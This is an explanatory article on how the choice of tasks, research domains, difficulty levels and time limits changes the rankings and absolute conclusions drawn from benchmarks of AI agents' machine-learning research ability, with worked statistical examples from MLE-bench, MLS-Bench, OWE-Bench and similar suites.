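# How the choice of tasks affects conclusions about AI research capability

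## What a benchmark score for AI research is made of

Benchmarks of AI research ability are sets of machine-learning problems that evaluators give to AI systems to find out how much of a machine-learning engineer's or scientist's work the systems can do. People use the results to rank systems. The results can also inform the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which want to know when AI could speed up its own development. Most benchmarks are small, often with between seven and about 140 problems, and a different set of problems might have ranked the systems differently. Evaluators can use statistics to partly determine whether it would have, starting with what goes into a single score.

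### One task from start to finish

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turns 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset, into problems for AI. One contest concerns the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Quantum-mechanical calculations give its strength accurately but take days or weeks per molecule, so chemists would like a fast approximation. The AI system gets a written description, about four million atom pairs with their correct values, the positions of the atoms, and a test file of further pairs without values. It writes code that trains a model, applies the model to the test file and saves one predicted number per pair. It has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU). It can check that its file has a valid format, but it does not see its score. A grading script then calculates the average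 error for each type of atom pair, takes the logarithm of each average, and averages the results across types. The raw score means little by itself, so *MLE-bench* compares it with the leaderboard of the human contest and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if it clears Kaggle's thresholds.

The atom-pair contest is a *task*, a self-contained problem with its own data, instructions, limits and grading rule. The 75 contests together are the *suite*. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators add a *scaffold*, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. The model and scaffold together are the *agent*. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task.

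An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout, Chan and colleagues recorded medals in 8.7% of runs with AIDE, a scaffold written for Kaggle contests, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, which are both general-purpose scaffolds. Runs with OpenHands and MLAB tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements, usually until time ran out.

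A benchmark's *headline comparison* is the claim people cite it for. For MLE-bench in 2024, it was that o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold won medals in 16.9% of runs, about twice the rate of GPT-4o with the same scaffold.

### Why the suites are small

Two well-known suites, RE-Bench from the evaluation organisation METR and *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), have only seven tasks each. The *MLRC-BENCH* tasks come from competitions at machine-learning conferences. *MLGym* has 13 tasks, which range, as listed in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), from predicting house prices to the strategy game Colonel Blotto. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to replicate 20 conference papers from scratch. AIRS-Bench also has 20 tasks, each with a published result to match or beat. MLE-bench has 75. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140, each of which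 involves improving one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimiser or a training objective.

Some suites look bigger than this if one counts sub-tasks or grading criteria. *ResearchGym* has five environments with 39 sub-tasks. PaperBench has 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, but they all belong to 20 papers. An agent that omits the script for reproducing its results fails every criterion about execution and results for that paper, so for comparing agents, PaperBench has 20 tasks. *MLR-Bench* (2025) is larger, with 201 tasks from conference workshops, and an automated judge reviews the papers that agents write.

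Tasks take a long time to build. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks of work with one of the paper's original authors. For AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues built and tried about 100 tasks and kept 20, partly to keep the benchmark manageable. Running the tasks also takes a lot of computing time, because the agent has to train models, often many times over. Lyu and colleagues report that running all of MLS-Bench takes 704.7 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. That is about five hours per task, or a little over a week in total on four H100s. They tested five models on the full suite and ten more on only a 30-task subset. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours. AIRS-Bench runs each of its 20 tasks at least ten times, for 24 hours each time, which comes to at least 4,800 GPU-hours for a single agent. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading a PaperBench submission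 with an automated judge costs about $66.

Evaluators have a fixed budget, which they can spend on more tasks, more runs of each task or more agents. Each option reduces a different kind of error.

### The four parts of a score

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, take scores apart with generalizability theory, a statistical method from the 1970s for working out which conclusions a measurement can support. In its simplest form the model is a sum:

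score = agent's general level + task difficulty + task interaction + run noise

An agent's general level is the average score it would get over all tasks of the kind in question. Task difficulty raises or lowers every agent's score by the same amount. The *task interaction* is how much better or worse an agent does on a particular task than its general level and the task's difficulty predict. Run noise is the variation in score when the same agent repeats the same task, and it can be large. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings about language models, reports high variance between runs even for the strongest agents.

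The invented example below has two agents and four tasks, and it leaves out run noise. Agent A's general level is 60 and agent B's is 50.

| Task | Difficulty | Interaction, A | Interaction, B | Score, A | Score, B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +18 | −18 | 88 | 42 | +46 |
| 2 | +20 | −6 | +6 | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −6 | +6 | 44 | 46 | −2 |
| 4 | −20 | −6 | +6 | 34 | 36 | −2 |
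| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | +10 |

Difficulty does not affect the gap between the agents, shown in the last column. If task 4 were another 20 points harder, both agents would lose 20 points on it and the gap would stay at −2. The interactions between agent and task do affect the gap. Agent A leads by ten points on average, but B is ahead on three of the four tasks, and a suite of only tasks 2, 3 and 4 would have put B first by two points. Extra runs would not remove this effect, because they average away the noise but not the interactions.

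Difficulty cancels only if both agents face the same tasks with the same weights. Public leaderboards often don't meet this condition, because many combinations of model, scaffold and task are missing. The sum is also a simplification. Two agents of very different levels both score zero on a task that nobody can solve, so the gap between them shrinks even if neither has a special weakness there. Hardy and colleagues, whose data are passes and failures, therefore add the parts as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which have no floor or ceiling. Changing the scale in this way can remove some of the apparent interaction.

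MLRC-Bench has a real case much like task 1. Zhang and colleagues score each task so that 0 is the baseline solution supplied with it and 100 is the best human entry. Among five models with the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or equal-best result on four of the seven tasks. But it scored −94.7 on the task of making a model forget part of its training data, which pulled its average down to −5.2, the lowest of the five. The published figures are the best of eight attempts, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the score. Zhang and colleagues looked at the code and attribute the score to the agent's method, which treated removing the unwanted data and preserving the useful knowledge as separate goals instead of optimising them together.

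### Fixed tasks and sampled tasks

How much the interactions matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a company's only recurring jobs are the four tasks in the table. Then A's 46-point advantage on task 1 is a real benefit and belongs in the average. Results on other tasks are irrelevant to this company, so run noise is the only uncertainty left.

People seldom cite research benchmarks in this way. The claim "Agent A is better at AI research" covers work outside the benchmark, so the benchmark's tasks are a sample from a wider population. The interactions then count as error, because a different sample would have produced different interactions. In the table, the gap between the agents varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 24 points. If the four tasks were a random sample, the average gap would have a standard error of 24/√4 = 12 points, which is larger than the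 ten-point lead. The small size of the suites matters because, with the same spread, the standard error would be 9 points with seven tasks but only 2 with 140.

Published error bars may reflect only how much a score varies when the same tasks are rerun. Chan and colleagues report o1-preview's result as 16.9% plus or minus 1.1, but the margin comes from repeating the same 75 contests 16 times each. It doesn't include how much the result might change with a different set of contests.

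The tasks are a sample only in a loose sense, because nobody drew them at random and there is no register of AI research problems to draw from. PaperBench comes fairly close to having one. Starace and colleagues wanted papers representative of current AI research and began with every paper that one 2024 conference had selected for a talk or a spotlight, but they then chose 20 by hand for suitability. Chan and colleagues cut 5,673 Kaggle contests to 586 by excluding those organised by Kaggle's users, then to 75 by manual screening. Wang and colleagues kept only papers whose core experiments can run within 24 hours on modest hardware.

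These are sensible filters, but they all favour problems that are cheap and easy to grade. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the Kaggle contests in their suite, MLE-bench, come with a clear problem statement, clean data and a metric, whereas finding those is often part of the work in real AI research. An agent that is especially good at vague problems would get no credit for it on MLE-bench, and reshuffling the 75 contests would not reveal the omission.

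Hand-picked tasks may also overlap. MLE-bench includes the herbarium contests of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and an agent that does well on one will probably do well on the others, so the 75 contests give somewhat less information than 75 independent draws would. Careful selection can also spread tasks more evenly than chance would be likely to, as in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, which has between eight and 18 tasks in each of 12 research areas. A formula for random samples may then overstate the uncertainty.

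Hardy and colleagues generalize only to the tasks that a benchmark's makers might have produced with the same methods of construction and grading. They add that a benchmark's results holding up on new tasks of this kind does not show that it represents all real-world uses. This seems the right way to read any statistical check on the task list. A ranking that would change with a new batch of similar tasks is weak evidence about research in general. Staying the same is a minimum requirement, and the filters are still a matter for judgement.

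### Three kinds of conclusion

The simplest conclusion to draw from a benchmark is which of two agents is better. The result depends on the gap between their general levels and on how well each agent does on particular tasks relative to its general level. If the gap is wide enough, almost any list of tasks will give the same order.

A full ranking has to put every pair of agents in the right order. Lupidi and colleagues rank 14 agents, which makes 91 pairs, and many of the pairs are close. On their scale, 0 is the worst result any agent produced and 1 is the best published human result. The top three agents average 0.39, 0.40 and 0.40. Small interactions between agents and tasks could reorder those three without casting doubt on their lead over the bottom three, which average 0.06 or less.

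Conclusions about an absolute level, such as "this agent wins medals in 17% of contests", depend most on the choice of tasks, because there is no comparison with a second agent to cancel out the tasks' difficulty. Agent A in the table, for example, averages 81 on tasks 1 and 2 but 39 on tasks 3 and 4. Safety policies that attach consequences to a threshold rely on such conclusions.

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are the usual measures of how closely two full rankings agree. Both are rank correlations that run from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical.

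Tau counts pairs. Suppose one suite ranks four agents W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and another ranks them X, Y, W, Z. Four agents make six pairs. The rankings agree on W–Z, X–Y, X–Z and Y–Z, and they disagree on W–X and W–Y. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Rho uses the distance that each agent moves. With n agents and no ties,

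rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

W moves two places, X and Y move one each, and Z stays put, so the squared moves add up to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. If the second suite had instead produced X, W, Z, Y, with two swaps between neighbours, tau would still be 0.33 but rho would be 0.60, because squaring counts a two-place move four times as much as a one-place move.

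The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. For two rankings of 14 agents, a tau of 0.9 still means that four or five of the 91 pairs are in the opposite order. Neither tau nor rho shows where in the ranking those pairs are. A swap between first and second place lowers both coefficients exactly as much as a swap between the last two places, but only the swap at the top changes which agent ranks first.

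## Choosing which research domains the tasks cover

The mix of research areas in a benchmark can determine which agent ranks first. Curators seldom choose that mix freely. They start from a source with plenty of problems and drop the ones they can't grade automatically or run cheaply, so the benchmark covers whichever areas are left.

### Where the tasks come from

Kaggle contests are a convenient source of tasks because each has data, a metric and a leaderboard of human entries. Published papers provide results to beat, and their code gives an agent something to improve. Evaluators can also write their own tasks, as METR did for RE-Bench. Lupidi and colleagues describe the RE-Bench tasks as language-model pretraining and coding.

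To build MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues applied nine criteria to the 586 Kaggle contests left after their first cut. At least two machine-learning engineers screened every contest in the benchmark. Among other things, a contest had to call for skills relevant to modern machine learning, have a clear description and a licence that permitted reuse, and use a metric that the evaluators could compute on their own machines. The researchers also set aside seven contests for developing agents.

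For AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues searched Papers with Code, a website that collected leaderboards of published results. They looked for datasets that were public, had separate training and test sets, and had a best result published between 2020 and 2025. They then checked each result against the paper that reported it.

Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) used the same website for *DeltaML-Bench* but wanted code repositories that an agent could improve. Automatic filters for recent papers with public materials and a clear metric left about 380 candidates. Workers then had 15 to 20 minutes per repository to install the software, find the data and start training on one GPU. They discarded any repository that crashed, lacked its data or would need more than 24 hours of training.

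Other curators start with a list of topics and build tasks to fit. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) has one task for each of eight problems taken from surveys of the field, including privacy, fairness and continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones). A new version (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has 18 tasks in ten areas. Lyu and colleagues built MLS-Bench around research questions that specialists in 12 areas already recognise.

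| Suite | Starting point | Last check | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 5,673 Kaggle contests, then 586 | Nine criteria, applied by engineers | 75, plus 7 for development |
| AIRS-Bench | Published leaderboards, about 100 tasks built | Cut to a manageable, accurate set | 20 |
| DeltaML-Bench | About 380 papers with code | Does training start on one GPU? | 48 |
| FML-bench | Eight research problems, later ten | Does one validation run finish within 40 minutes? | 18 |
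| MLS-Bench | Research questions in 12 areas | Do existing methods reach their published results? | 140 |

Each MLS-Bench task lets the agent change only the component it has to improve. The task supplies at least three existing methods for comparison and tests the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets. Lyu and colleagues re-implemented each existing method using only the code that an agent may edit. If a method fell short of its published performance, they revised the set-up. When they shrank an experiment to save computing time, they required the existing methods to keep their published ranking.

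### What the filters remove

Automatic grading excludes problems without an agreed metric. MLE-bench also requires every answer to be a table of predictions, which rules out contests where the entry is a program that plays a game. It requires training and test data to come from the same distribution, so that Chan and colleagues could make a new test set from the public training data. This excludes problems about coping with unfamiliar data, which one of the original FML-bench tasks covers.

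The two suites also differ in their use of familiar datasets. Chan and colleagues avoided data widely used outside Kaggle and gave MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as an example. Five of the eight original FML-bench tasks use versions of MNIST or the similarly common CIFAR-10. Zou and colleagues wanted a baseline that could be trained and evaluated within two hours, which is easy with small, well-known image collections. However, a language model is also more likely to have seen good solutions for these datasets before.

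Licensing and public-availability requirements exclude work on private data from benchmarks, and limits on computing exclude most research on large models. Requiring reproducible baselines excludes untidy code, but it also excludes new topics. For example, an area can supply an MLS-Bench task only if it has at least three published methods for the same problem.

These filters can produce very different suites from the same source. AIRS-Bench and DeltaML-Bench both draw on Papers with Code. In AIRS-Bench, nine of the 20 tasks concern text, and none of the seven categories is computer vision. In DeltaML-Bench, 23 of the 48 tasks are computer vision and one concerns text. Neither mix can accurately represent machine-learning research, and a model that is especially strong in vision would have an advantage on DeltaML-Bench but not on AIRS-Bench.

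### Five models in twelve areas

In May 2026, Lyu and colleagues published results by area for five models on all 140 MLS-Bench tasks. The models used the same scaffold and had up to 20 actions, including three tests, before submitting a final method. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the best existing method on a given metric scores 50.

| Area | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
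|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 18 | 35.0 | **43.8** | 34.7 | 41.1 | 38.1 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | 14 | **36.6** | 27.1 | 34.6 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 | **28.2** | 26.9 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Optimisation and theory | 13 | **50.1** | 42.9 | 45.4 | 27.7 | 29.9 |
| Robotics | 12 | **45.6** | 31.9 | 21.1 | 30.5 | 19.9 |
| Vision and generation | 11 | 31.2 | **34.4** | 21.4 | 18.2 | 22.3 |
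| Deep learning | 11 | 38.5 | **44.8** | 31.6 | 33.7 | 30.9 |
| Systems and efficiency | 10 | **41.9** | 38.0 | 22.5 | 28.3 | 18.1 |
| AI for science | 10 | 28.2 | **34.4** | 23.1 | 20.7 | 17.6 |
| Time series | 10 | 29.8 | **34.7** | 19.5 | 25.7 | 16.8 |
| Structured and causal reasoning | 10 | **39.9** | 25.8 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 16.2 |
| Trustworthy learning | 8 | 27.6 | 33.5 | **39.4** | 26.2 | 31.2 |
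| Average of areas | | **36.0** | 34.9 | 27.8 | 26.3 | 23.2 |

Claude leads overall by about one point. It is first in six areas, Gemini is first in five, and GPT-5.4 is first only in trustworthy learning, which covers attacks on models, privacy and unlearning.

A suite of only the 18 language-model tasks would have put Gemini first and Claude fourth, behind DeepSeek and Qwen. A suite on robotics would have given Claude a lead of almost 14 points. One on causal reasoning would have put Claude first, DeepSeek second and Gemini fourth. One on trustworthy learning would have ranked GPT-5.4 as the best of the five models and Claude as one of the weakest. Suites on deep learning, time series, AI for science, or vision and generation would each have put Gemini first and Claude second.

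The choice of domains also affects whether AI agents appear to outperform existing methods. The best existing methods average 42.6 across the areas, and no model reaches that average. But in optimisation and theory, existing methods score 41.3, and Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all score higher. A benchmark covering only this area would have suggested that AI agents outperform human-designed methods.

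Each area has few enough tasks for luck in which ones were chosen to matter. If the gaps between models varied across tasks as much as the gap between the invented agents A and B, the average gap would change by about 8 points from one batch of eight tasks to the next, and by about 6 points with batches of 18. With that much variation, GPT-5.4's 5.9-point lead over Gemini in trustworthy learning could easily be luck, while Gemini's 8.8-point lead over Claude on language models would be some evidence of a real difference. The leads were fairly stable within runs. In ten of the 12 areas, the model with the best final score also had the best score on its first test.

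The table is better evidence about domains than about which model to use now. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were available in May 2026, but Lyu and colleagues ran them only on the 30-task subset.

### How much weight each area gets

The overall scores above are averages of the 12 area scores, so each area counts for 8.3% of the total. Averaging over tasks would give language models a weight of 12.9% (18 of 140 tasks) and trustworthy learning 5.7%. Since Claude does badly on language models, one might expect it to do worse under task averaging.

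It doesn't. Weighting the published area scores by their numbers of tasks gives Claude 36.4 and Gemini 35.2, and all five models stay in the same order. The change in the gap between two models is

change in gap = sum over areas of (area's share of tasks − 1/12) × (gap in that area)

The extra weight on language models reduces Claude's lead over Gemini by 0.4 points. More weight on classical and adaptive learning, where Claude is well ahead, and less on trustworthy learning, where it is behind, restore about 0.3 points. Smaller shifts make up the rest. Weighting matters only when the larger areas tend to favour one of the two models, which is not the case here.

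Deliberately chosen weights could still reverse the result. Gemini would lead if language models counted for more than about 19% of the total and the other 11 areas shared the rest equally. Someone mainly interested in how AI companies build their products could easily defend a higher weight for language models.

The choice between the two averages matters much more when some domains have far more tasks than others. Moukpe and colleagues compared a standard scaffold with their own, ARG, which explores several lines of solution and backtracks. In six-hour runs with Claude Sonnet 4, the standard scaffold had an average success rate of 24.5% over the 48 DeltaML-Bench tasks, and ARG had 30.2%. Weighting the five domains equally changes these averages to 19.0% and 43.1%, which increases ARG's advantage from about 6 points to about 24.

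The growth comes from the only text task, summarising news articles, which went from no successes in four runs to four out of four. This task makes up 2% of an average over tasks but 20% of an average over domains. Averaging only the other four domains brings ARG's advantage back to about 5 points. Moukpe and colleagues themselves average over tasks, and they warn readers to treat the perfect score on text with caution.

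The cost of equal domain weights can be expressed as an effective number of tasks. If scores vary by about the same amount in every domain, an equal average over K domains with n₁, n₂, … tasks is as precise as a simple average over

K² / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_K)

tasks. For MLS-Bench this comes to 134, hardly fewer than the actual 140. For DeltaML-Bench it is 18 out of 48, because the single text task contributes so much of the uncertainty.

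Averaging over tasks avoids this problem, but each domain's weight then depends on how many tasks it happens to have. AIRS-Bench averages over tasks, as *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) notes, so molecules and proteins, with five tasks, have five times the influence of mathematics, which has one. Nothing about the two subjects justifies that ratio. It is probably best to choose weights that fit the claim being made, and then make sure that every heavily weighted domain has more than two tasks.

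### Areas with a single task

One task per area is not enough to distinguish an agent's ability in that area from its luck with the task. The original FML-bench had only one task in each of its eight areas. Most areas in the 2026 version have two, so researchers can check how well an agent's results on one predict its results on the other.

A single task sometimes represents its research domain very badly. Two of the tasks ask agents to improve self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to represent images without labels, but each starts from a different code library. Zou and colleagues ran six agents on both tasks, all using GPT-5.4. Autoresearch, a simple agent that keeps a change to the code only if it improves the result, came first on one task and last on the other. If the suite had included only one of these tasks, a reader would have concluded that Autoresearch was either the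 best or the worst of the six agents for this kind of research.

AIRS-Bench has two tasks in its code category, one on generating code and the other on retrieving it. *AIRA_2* (2026), which presents a newer research agent, reports three runs on each. All three runs beat the best published result on code generation, but none did on retrieval. If Lupidi and colleagues had kept only one of these tasks, their choice would have determined whether the agent appeared to surpass human researchers on code.

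FML-bench's main finding also changed when the benchmark grew from eight tasks to 18. With eight tasks, Zou and colleagues reported that agents that explored a wider variety of solutions did better. With 18, they found that a simple step-by-step search almost matched the best agent, and that the same measure of variety correlated only weakly with success (0.09), which could easily be due to chance. The new tasks may not be the reason, because the rest of the experiment had changed too, including the language model.

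### Broad suites and narrow ones

Lyu and colleagues argue for covering many domains because benchmarks tied to one component or subfield can't show whether an agent's skill carries over to other areas. Moukpe and colleagues add that variety makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting patterns specific to a single domain. These arguments are convincing if the benchmark is meant to support a claim about AI research in general.

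Many people who cite these benchmarks care about a narrower range of research. A company that wants to know whether AI could speed up its own development cares mostly about language models. Progress on robot control or traffic forecasting is of little use to it, and a high average across domains could hide weakness in language model research. RE-Bench uses tasks close to this kind of work for this reason.

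The MLS-Bench results offer a rough test of whether a broad ranking can substitute for a narrow one. In ten of the 12 areas, the ranking of the five models agrees moderately or well with the overall ranking, with Kendall's tau between 0.4 and 0.8. In the other two, language models and trustworthy learning, tau is zero. On language models, five of the ten pairs of models are in the same order as in the overall ranking and five are reversed. Five models are too few for precise figures, but the overall ranking did not predict the rankings in the two areas of most obvious interest to people worried about advanced AI.

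This favours a narrow suite for a narrow claim, but a narrow suite gives less precise results. Going from 140 tasks to 18 multiplies the standard error by about 2.8, if gaps between models vary as much within the area as across the whole suite. The boundary of the area is also debatable. Building a language model involves optimisers, network architectures and efficient use of hardware, which MLS-Bench places in other areas. Averaging the language-model score with the scores for those areas (deep learning, optimisation and theory, and systems and efficiency) puts Gemini ahead of Claude by 42.4 to 41.4. This reduces Gemini's lead from 8.8 points to 1, and DeepSeek and Qwen fall well behind both.

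Sorting tasks by subject may also miss differences that matter more. Zou and colleagues divided the FML-bench tasks by how often small changes to the code brought an improvement. Autoresearch ranked first of seven agents on the tasks where small changes often helped, and sixth on those where they rarely did. The researchers chose this division after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on new tasks. If it holds, a suite could cover every area of machine learning and still favour one style of agent because most of its tasks reward small changes.

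Even a suite on the right subject may differ greatly from the research that readers want to draw conclusions about. The pretraining tasks in MLS-Bench use models with 345 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading commercial models. Lyu and colleagues require existing methods to rank in the same order on a task as they do in published results. This gives some assurance that results carry over to larger experiments, but only for methods that people have already tried at both sizes, which excludes an agent's new ideas.

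## Choosing the difficulty of the tasks and the time allowed

Two suites that cover the same research areas can rank agents differently if one has harder tasks or gives agents more time. Curators choose the difficulty and the time limit, usually with the cost of running the suite in mind, and neither has an obviously correct value.

### How curators rate difficulty

Chan and colleagues rated the difficulty of each contest in MLE-bench by estimating how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time models take to train. They rated 22 contests low (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours).

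Early agents' results matched these ratings only loosely. OpenAI's o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold won medals in 34.3% of its runs on contests rated low, 8.8% on those rated medium and 10.0% on those rated high. GPT-4o also did slightly better on high contests than on medium ones. This can happen because a sensible solution seldom wins a medal. In a contest with more than 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%, so an engineer might write a decent entry in an hour and still finish well short of a medal. Newer agents' results fit the ratings better. Most of the top agents on the public leaderboard in February 2026 won medals in around 60% of runs on medium contests and 40% on high ones.

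Timing people is more reliable than guessing how long a task takes, but it requires a task with a clear end. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, includes six tasks from RE-Bench in which people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so there was no finishing time to measure. The paper therefore counts all six as eight-hour tasks and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. By this measure the six tasks are equally difficult, even if one is much harder for agents than the others.

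Curators can also define difficulty by pass rate, the share of agents or runs that solve a task. Pass rates directly measure how hard a task is for agents, but they depend on which agents the curator tries and go out of date as agents improve.

### Tasks that everyone or no one solves

A task that every agent solves, or that no agent solves, cannot change how the agents rank by average score, because they all score the same on it. Statisticians call the first case a ceiling effect and the second a floor effect.

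Tasks close to the floor or ceiling are not much more useful. Suppose that agent A's odds of solving any task are three times agent B's. On a task that B solves 50% of the time, A succeeds 75% of the time, a gap of 25 points. On a task that B solves 2% of the time, A succeeds 5.8% of the time, and on one that B solves 98% of the time, A succeeds 99.3% of the time. The difference in ability is the same in all three cases, but detecting it takes far more runs on the very hard and very easy tasks.

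When MLE-bench came out, many of its contests were too hard for any of the agents tested. Chan and colleagues sorted the contests into 19 categories, and in eight of them, including object detection, image segmentation and forecasting, none of their six agents won a medal, so those contests did not affect how the agents ranked. If only 30 of a suite's 75 tasks separate two agents, a 10-point lead on those 30 becomes a 4-point lead overall, and the evidence for it is about as strong as a 30-task suite would give.

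Scores on the 22 low contests are now approaching the maximum. Several agents win medals in 75% to 80% of their runs on these contests, and if the agents mostly win the same ones, only a handful are still useful for comparing them.

A finer score can show progress that a floor effect would hide. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents mainly by their percentile among a contest's human entrants, because an agent could climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile without any change in its medal rate.

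Curators can deal with the ceiling by keeping only hard tasks. The pool for *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, had 599 tasks on which leading models scored too well to be told apart, so its makers kept only the hardest groups. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) rejected a task if a leading agent got, on average, two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated best result. Its 26 engineering tasks include six in machine learning.

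Such filters can be unfair to the models that curators use to find the hard tasks. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this on language-understanding questions. Filtering questions with a given model never improved that model's rank. On the hardest versions of two of the datasets, all the models answered between 35% and 45% of questions correctly, so a few answers could change their order.

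Cole and colleagues filtered OWE-Bench's tasks with four models, to avoid penalising any one of them too heavily. The four included GPT-6 Astra and the predecessor of Claude Fable 5.2, but not Fable 5.2 itself. Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6%, compared with Astra's 44.2%, and some of that 10-point lead may therefore come from the filter.

### A lead that depends on the mix

The results of two agents on the MLE-bench leaderboard show how much the proportion of easy tasks can matter. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 has a medal rate of 35.1% over all 75 contests, and Neo, a multi-agent system, has 34.2%. The last column of the table shows what their medal rates would be on a suite of 5 low-, 20 medium- and 5 high-difficulty contests, based on their average results at each difficulty.

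| Medal rate, % | Low (22) | Medium (38) | High (15) | All 75 | Mix of 5/20/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 68.18 | 21.05 | 22.22 | 35.1 | 29.1 |
| Neo | 48.48 | 29.82 | 24.44 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Gap | +19.7 | −8.8 | −2.2 | +0.9 | −2.9 |

R&D-Agent is far ahead of Neo on low contests and behind on medium and high ones. The low contests add 22/75 × 19.7 = 5.8 points to its overall lead, and the medium and high contests subtract 4.9. In the last column, low contests make up a sixth of the suite instead of 29%, and Neo scores higher. Neo leads whenever low contests make up less than about 26% of the suite, if medium and high contests keep their present ratio. Neo would rank higher if Chan and colleagues had included 18 low contests instead of 22, with the same average results in each group.

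The 5/20/5 mix comes from the smaller suite that Hambardzumyan and colleagues use, but the calculation only reweights averages. Nobody reran the agents for it, and they might do better or worse than average on the 30 contests in that suite. The overall gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. The published standard errors imply about 1 point of uncertainty on the 0.9-point lead and 2 points on the 2.9-point lead. The opposite gaps on low and medium contests are clearer, at more than three standard errors each.

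Neo also had more time per contest than R&D-Agent (36 hours versus 12), which could explain some of its advantage on medium contests.

### How extra time changes the order

If agent B trails agent A at a short time limit, B will lead at a longer one only if its gain from the extra time exceeds A's by more than the original gap. If every agent gains about the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and the shorter, cheaper limit is good enough.

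In 2024, agents made little use of extra time. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours per contest instead of 24, and its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours. Changing the number of GPUs made no clear difference. The medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. In the logs the researchers read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU.

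PiEvolve, a more recent agent on the leaderboard, gained more from a much smaller time extension. Its medal rate was 52.0% with 12 hours per contest and 61.3% with 24. ML-Master 2.0 scored 56.4% with 24 hours, so PiEvolve ranks below it with 12 hours and above it with 24, though both differences from ML-Master 2.0 are a little less than twice their standard errors. Most of PiEvolve's gain came from medium contests, where its medal rate rose from 45.6% to 58.8%. It rose by only 6 points on low contests and 4 on high ones, so a suite of only low contests would have shown a smaller gain from the extra time.

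Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent, AIRA_2, for 72 hours. With Gemini 3.0, its average percentile was 71.8 after 24 hours, just behind the 72.7 of a rival agent, CobraAgent, and rose to 76.0 after 72 hours. They give no 72-hour result for CobraAgent, so AIRA_2's later lead is over an agent that had a third of the time. Even with equal time, the agents would have had unequal computing resources, since AIRA_2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent one.

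Two stripped-down versions of AIRA_2 make a fairer comparison. One has a single GPU, and the other keeps all eight but lets the agent measure its own progress instead of scoring every attempt on the same hidden data.

| Average percentile | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, self-measured progress | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The version with eight GPUs starts slightly ahead and then stalls, which a 24-hour limit would have hidden. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stall to lucky measurements, which lead the agent to build on solutions that aren't better. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the early lead means little, but the stall fits their explanation.

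In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues limit actions and tests instead of hours. Between the first test and the final submission, all five models gained between 6.7 and 8.4 points, too similar to change their overall order. The leader changed in only two areas. In optimisation and theory, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best first results, at 42.7 to Claude Opus 4.6's 31.3, but it barely improved, and Claude overtook it to finish on 50.1. In time series, Claude led at first and Gemini overtook it.

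### A reversal between leading models

The clearest recent reversal comes from OWE-Bench. Cole and colleagues gave each task its own time limit, between 4 and 18 hours, then reran six models with limits from 1/128 to 1/2 of the original. The table shows the four strongest models. For a typical task, 1/8 of the original limit is about an hour.

| Score, % | 1/32 of limit | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
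|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | **54.6** |
| GPT-6 Astra | **14.7** | **27.6** | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
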